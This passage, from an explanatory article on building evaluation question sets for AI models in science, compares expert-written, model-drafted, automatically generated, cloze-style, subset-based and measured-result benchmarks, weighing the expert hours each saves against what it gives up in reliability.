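(1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*))² > (*c* + 3) / (*c* + 1).

| Chance that one expert is right | Three answers are better if writing a question costs more than |
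|---|---|
| 80% | 1.7 expert answers |
| 90% | 4.1 expert answers |
| 95% | 9 expert answers |

In the worked example, half the drafts fail, so each surviving question takes eight hours to write. If another expert can answer it in an hour, *c* is 8. Collecting three answers per question is then worthwhile if experts are right 90% of the time, but not 95%. If the question takes four hours to answer, *c* is 2, and three answers are worthwhile only if experts are right less than about 82% of the time. Counting the writer's own answer, which this calculation leaves out, would make extra checks somewhat less valuable.

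The proof also assumes that experts make their mistakes independently and are right more often than not on every question. Both assumptions may be false in a specialised field. If each person has a 60% chance of relying on the outdated evidence for s-wave pairing, the majority of three will be wrong 65% of the time. Asking one person who knows the later experiments is better than polling people who don't. The proof also covers only yes-or-no questions, and Dorner and Hardt leave questions with more possible answers as an open problem.

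The argument for grading more questions is strongest when the questions already exist and only the grading remains. With enough time to grade 402 answers, the superconductivity panel could grade the answers to all 67 questions once or to 22 of them three times. For ranking the systems, the proof suggests grading every question once, though it covers yes-or-no labels rather than open-ended grades. But then nobody learns how often the graders disagree. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels for a small sample to find out where the instructions are unclear. Giving 10 of the 67 questions to a second grader would add 60 answers to grade, about 23 hours of work at the materials scientists' pace.

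## Cheaper methods and what they give up

Writing the questions takes most of the expert hours spent on a question set, so having a machine write them saves the most. Other methods reuse old questions, turn sentences from papers into tests, or score a model's work against measured data.

| Method | What goes in | What the machine does | What experts still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine drafts with an expert check | Papers from the field | Writes each question and its key, and tests both | Read and correct every question |
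| Fully automatic questions | Papers and their figures | Writes, revises and rates the questions | Nothing |
| Unfinished sentences | Papers from the field | Cuts sentences off before a technical term | Choose the papers |
| Assembly from old questions | A large stock of existing questions | Finds the relevant ones and adds wrong options | Describe the topic |
| Subsets | A finished set and several models' answers to it | Picks fewer questions | Nothing new |
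| Measured results | Data whose true values stay hidden | Scores each solution with a formula | Choose the formula and build reference solutions |

### Questions drafted by a model and checked by experts

Redpine is a Swedish company that gives AI systems access to scientific papers. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, 2026) describes how the company used two Claude models to make a set of medical questions.

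1. Claude Opus 5 writes a question about a paper without seeing the paper's results, so that it reads like something a doctor would ask.
2. The model then writes a key of two to four claims, each tied to a quotation from the paper. Software confirms that the quotations are real, and passages from other papers help to decide how firmly the key can state each claim.
3. Claude Sonnet 5 answers the question three times: once from the paper, once from a different source and once from memory. If the answer from memory covers half the key or more, the question may be too easy, and the software flags it.
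4. A specialist reads the question, the key and the evidence, and can approve, edit or reject them.

One question is about how frailty affects stroke risk in patients with two particular heart conditions. According to the answer key, a correct answer says that frailer patients have more strokes, that the risk rises steadily with frailty, and that other risk factors may explain part of the link. An answer is wrong if it recommends changing anti-clotting treatment because a patient is frail.

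Three specialists reviewed 180 questions. They left 125 unchanged, reworded 40, edited the answer keys of 14 and dropped one. If drafts were always this good, the 200-question worked example would need about 400 hours of review instead of 2,400 hours of writing and review. The review time would rise to about 1,600 hours if both reviewers spent four hours solving each question.

So few edits could mean that the drafts were good or that the review was lenient. Several machine checks, including one by a model that imitated the specialists' earlier verdicts, had already removed the worst drafts. But the specialists also saw each answer key before forming their own answer, which makes it easy to agree with it.

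Specialists may also have tried to change some of the 125 "unchanged" questions. The software rejects an edit to a key if it noticeably changes how well the three test answers match the key. This stops a specialist from making a question too easy, but it can also preserve an outdated key. If a specialist corrects a claim because a paper's finding has since been overturned, the test answer based on that paper still contains the old claim. That answer matches the new key less well, so the software keeps the old key. Dorm and Vesterbacka don't report how many edits the software rejected.

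The same three specialists later marked whether models' answers contained the required claims, and agreed with one another only moderately (an average kappa of 0.48). Marking answers is a different task from editing drafts, but the moderate agreement suggests that another reviewer might have made different edits. A more direct test would be to plant errors in some of the drafts and count how many the reviewers catch.

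The company was also testing its own product. Every question comes from a paper in Redpine's collection, and 74 of the 179 papers are behind a paywall. A model stated 80.1% of the required claims when it could search both the collection and the web, and 70.2% when it could search only the web. The lead was 15 points on the paywalled papers and seven on the free ones. This is reasonable evidence that access to the papers helps, but a set drawn from another collection might show a smaller lead. Redpine has released the questions, answer keys and model answers, so outside specialists can check them.

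### Questions that no expert checks

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) produced *SPM-Bench*, a set of 2,703 questions about microscope images from 825 papers, without asking a microscopist to write or check any of them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions from the figures and accompanying text, and another model suggested improvements. The set is named after scanning probe microscopes, which move a fine tip across a surface and can show single atoms, but more than half of the images come from electron microscopes, which work differently.

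Four models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba rated the quality of a sample of 200 questions. Their average ratings ranged from 3.86 to 4.71 out of 5. Xiao and colleagues report an overall average of 4.08, but the mean of the four averages is about 4.3. They call the result strong evidence of "near-expert quality".

Relying on models to confirm the answers is circular, because the test is meant to find out whether models understand microscope images. If the models that write and rate the questions have all learned the same mistake, the raters will approve a wrong key.

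Using raters from four companies helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 keys are wrong and each rater misses half of the wrong ones. All four will miss only about six if their mistakes are independent, but 50 if they all miss the same half. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors, and that the overlap is larger between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Replacing the raters with more accurate models might therefore make their mistakes more alike.

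The test scores can't settle the matter either. GPT-5.5, the strictest rater, matched the key exactly on 55% of the questions, while the older GPT-5.2 matched it on 71%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the newer model is more cautious, but GPT-5.5 could also have been right in some cases where the key was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash matched the key on only 53% of the questions in the test it had written. It may have needed the text it had when it wrote the questions, or some of the keys may not follow from the images.

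A microscopist could resolve much of this by checking the same 200 questions. If 10% of the answer keys were wrong, a sample of that size would estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points. The check would take 100 hours at half an hour per question, compared with more than 32,000 hours to write the whole set at 12 hours per question.

### Tests made from unfinished sentences

Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, use sentences from published research instead of machine-written questions. Their software picks about 300 key terms from a field's abstracts and finds sentences in the full papers that are close in meaning to each term. It then cuts each sentence off just before a technical word, which the model has to supply.

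In one example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, the sentence breaks off after "involved the use of an Experience". The missing word is "Replay", from experience replay, a technique for reusing what the program has already tried. A language model ranks every possible next word, and its score is the position of the correct word in that ranking. A model that ranks "Replay" first gets the best possible score, while one that ranks it 500th probably hasn't learned the technique.

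Sharma and colleagues compared the results with those on 281 unfinished sentences taken by hand from a deep learning textbook and found a correlation of 0.99 across six models. They also trained copies of one model on papers from different fields. The copies trained on fields close to artificial intelligence completed sentences about artificial intelligence better than those trained on distant fields such as materials science.

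The evidence is weaker outside artificial intelligence. For physics, biology and economics, the comparison was with sentences written by Claude Sonnet 4. Sharma and colleagues justify this by noting that Claude's sentences on artificial intelligence had a correlation of 0.91 with the textbook's. But with only six models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.99. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training).

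The textbook test also uses unfinished sentences, so even a perfect correlation can't show that skill at completing sentences predicts other skills. A model can learn that "replay" usually follows "experience" without being able to identify when experience replay fails. The method doesn't test whether a model can weigh two experiments, find a mistake in a derivation or explain why specialists disagree.

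It also treats every published sentence as correct. If an early paper says that the pairing in an electron-doped cuprate is s-wave, "s-wave" is scored as the right answer, and a model that has learned otherwise from later experiments gets a worse score. A specialist could limit the collection to recent papers, which would also reduce contamination, but would still have to decide which of those papers to trust.

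The method is best suited to choosing a model for further training in a field or tracking what a model learns during training. It needs the model's full ranking of possible next words, which developers of commercial models generally don't provide.

### Reusing questions and using fewer of them

*SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with about two million existing questions and answers. A small model tags each question with topics from a list of 642, each about as specific as a textbook chapter title. When a user describes the test they want, three large models choose the ten most relevant topics. Software ranks the questions by how many of these topics they match, and the large models find the point in the ranking where questions stop being relevant. The software then selects 100 questions that represent the range of difficulty, and a model adds wrong options to make them multiple-choice.

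Taking the 100 most relevant questions would be simpler, but Gu and colleagues found that it gave worse rankings. They suspect that those questions cover textbook facts, so nearly every model answers them correctly.

Ten models were ranked with the assembled tests and with expert-made tests on 11 topics in chemistry and health. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.89 across topics, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The same model came first in both rankings on eight of the 11 topics. Tests that GPT-5 wrote without any source data had much lower correlations with the expert-made tests, from −0.11 to 0.52.

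The expert-made tests are themselves an uncertain standard, since some had only 40 or 50 questions. In materials science, the assembled test had a correlation of 0.42 with the expert-made one, but two expert-made tests had a correlation of only 0.31 with each other.

Three master's students checked 50 of the converted chemistry questions and judged 92% correct and 70% relevant. A test with the same proportions of correct and relevant questions may be good enough to rank models roughly, but not to measure how often a model is wrong about a particular topic.

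If a finished set is too large to run in full, a random subset can estimate the score. Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026), in *MINCE*, ran seven models on several full benchmarks. They drew 10,000 random subsets of each size and measured how much the models' scores varied. They stopped increasing the size when it no longer helped much, then fixed one subset for future use. For MMLU-Pro, they needed 1,500 of the 12,032 questions. For four models not used to choose the size, the subset scores differed from the full scores by 0.8 points on average.

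In *DISCO* (2025), scores on 100 random questions differed from the full scores by about 3.5 points on average, which is about what the standard error formula predicts. Under the same formula, the expected error grows as the number of questions falls.

More sophisticated ways of choosing questions don't always make a subset more accurate. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) selected the MMLU questions that best separated strong models from weak ones, and the subsets overstated the full scores by about 8 points. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) found that a carefully chosen random subset was about as accurate as the best learned selections, even when those used data from hundreds of models.

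Some methods also use earlier models' answers to predict how a new model would do on questions it isn't given. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways of estimating full scores on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. The predictions became much less accurate for models stronger than the earlier ones, because they rely on the new model behaving like its predecessors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the approach fails "just when it is most needed", with new models of unknown ability.

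Reusing or selecting existing questions does not help a field that has none yet. *SciCustom* can assemble a test for a topic that lacks one, as Gu and colleagues did for a class of organic reactions, but only if people have already written relevant questions for other purposes. Its topic list also leaves out mathematics and theoretical physics. Testing on a subset of questions reduces computing, and also expert grading if people mark the answers, but someone has to write the full set first.

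Grading only a sample of the questions reduces the work, but in a small field it makes the scores much less precise. If the superconductivity panel had graded a random 34 of its 67 questions, each score would have estimated the result on all 67 only to within about 12 points.

### Scoring by measured results

Some research problems don't need a written answer key because the data contain the answer. *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes STEMBench, a set of 12 research problems in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. A model gets data and up to an hour to write and run programs. Software then scores the result on hidden data, with the measures that researchers in the field use to compare their own methods.

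In one problem, the model has to give a range for the strength of a Higgs boson signal in simulated particle collisions. Narrower ranges score better, but only if the ranges contain the true value often enough, so a model can't win by making them too narrow.

To put the scores in context, the organisers ran two reference solutions for each problem. The naive reference uses no knowledge of the field; for example, it might give the same range for every data set. The expert reference reproduces a published method. On seven of the 12 problems, at least one of the eight models tested beat the expert reference on average. The table shows the other five. The percentages in its last column are based on unrounded reference scores, so they can differ slightly from those calculated with the rounded figures.

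| Problem | Naive reference | Best model | Expert reference | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range for the Higgs signal | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 28% |
| Predicting how a simulated brain responds to stimulation | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 34% |
| Recovering nerve activity from brain scans | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 52% |
| Estimating hidden settings of a brain simulation | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 76% |
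| Recognising autism in brain scans from other hospitals | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 93% |

A score of 0.29 on the autism problem is close to the published method's 0.31, which is low because brain scans from different hospitals are hard to compare. Without the references, a reader might take 0.29 for a poor result and 0.48 on the Higgs problem for a better one. Models can score higher than the expert reference, so a problem can still be used to rank models that have passed it.

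Experts have to choose the measure, prepare the data and get both references working, but testing each new model then takes none of their time. A flawed measure can still give misleading results, since a model may score well without doing good science. The organisers added some safeguards. For example, a solution whose equations break its stated physical laws gets zero for that part of its score. They have not yet checked whether specialists who don't know the scores would rank the solutions in the same order.

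This approach suits sciences where researchers can hide a known result and agree on how to measure success. Particle physicists and astronomers have large shared data sets and have run public competitions with fixed scoring rules. When the data are simulated, the organisers know the true values because they set them. Avanesyan and colleagues also required every problem to have a known solution, which excludes open questions.

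Parts of superconductivity research could qualify. Testers could hide the measured temperatures at which certain materials become superconducting and ask a model to predict them. But a model could predict them well without being able to explain why the electrons pair. The pairing mechanism in cuprates could not be tested this way because it has no accepted explanation to hide.

### Mapping opinion in the superconductivity literature

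When a field has no settled answer, researchers can survey the claims in its papers. Cheng and colleagues did this to map opinion on superconductivity. They began with 179,538 papers and kept the most cited tenth from each year, which left about 18,000. Specialists labelled 25 abstracts to show OpenAI's GPT-5 mini how to score them. The model then scored each paper from 0 to 5 on its support for each of nine mechanisms. Specialists would have needed about 1,500 hours to read 18,000 abstracts at five minutes each.

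Cheng and colleagues tested whether the scores were stable on 50 randomly chosen papers by rewording the instructions and the abstracts, changing how much randomness the model used, and trying other OpenAI models. The overall pattern of scores changed little, and the largest differences were between models.

Fifty papers is a small sample for nine mechanisms. Only about 30% of the full collection supported any mechanism, so a typical sample of 50 would contain about 15 such papers. At 1.8 mechanisms per paper, that is roughly three examples per mechanism.

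A larger sample would still measure only consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. For example, a model that mistakes a passing mention of a mechanism for support may do so however the instructions are worded, and other models from the same company may make the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that a model that asserts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them, so inconsistency does prove that there is an error.

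The results fit some things physicists already know. For example, the model linked magnetic explanations of pairing most strongly to neutron scattering, a standard way to study magnetism. This makes it unlikely that the scores are arbitrary, but it doesn't show how often the model misreads a paper. To find out, specialists could score a few hundred other abstracts without seeing the model's scores, then compare their scores with the model's. The study's main text reports no such comparison.

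Even a perfect match would show only that the model reports the papers' opinions accurately. Those opinions may be wrong, and there can be many papers on a mechanism because it is older or easier to study. Cheng and colleagues say that their method cannot determine which mechanism is right. The map could still help specialists write a rubric for balance by showing which explanations a fair answer should mention.
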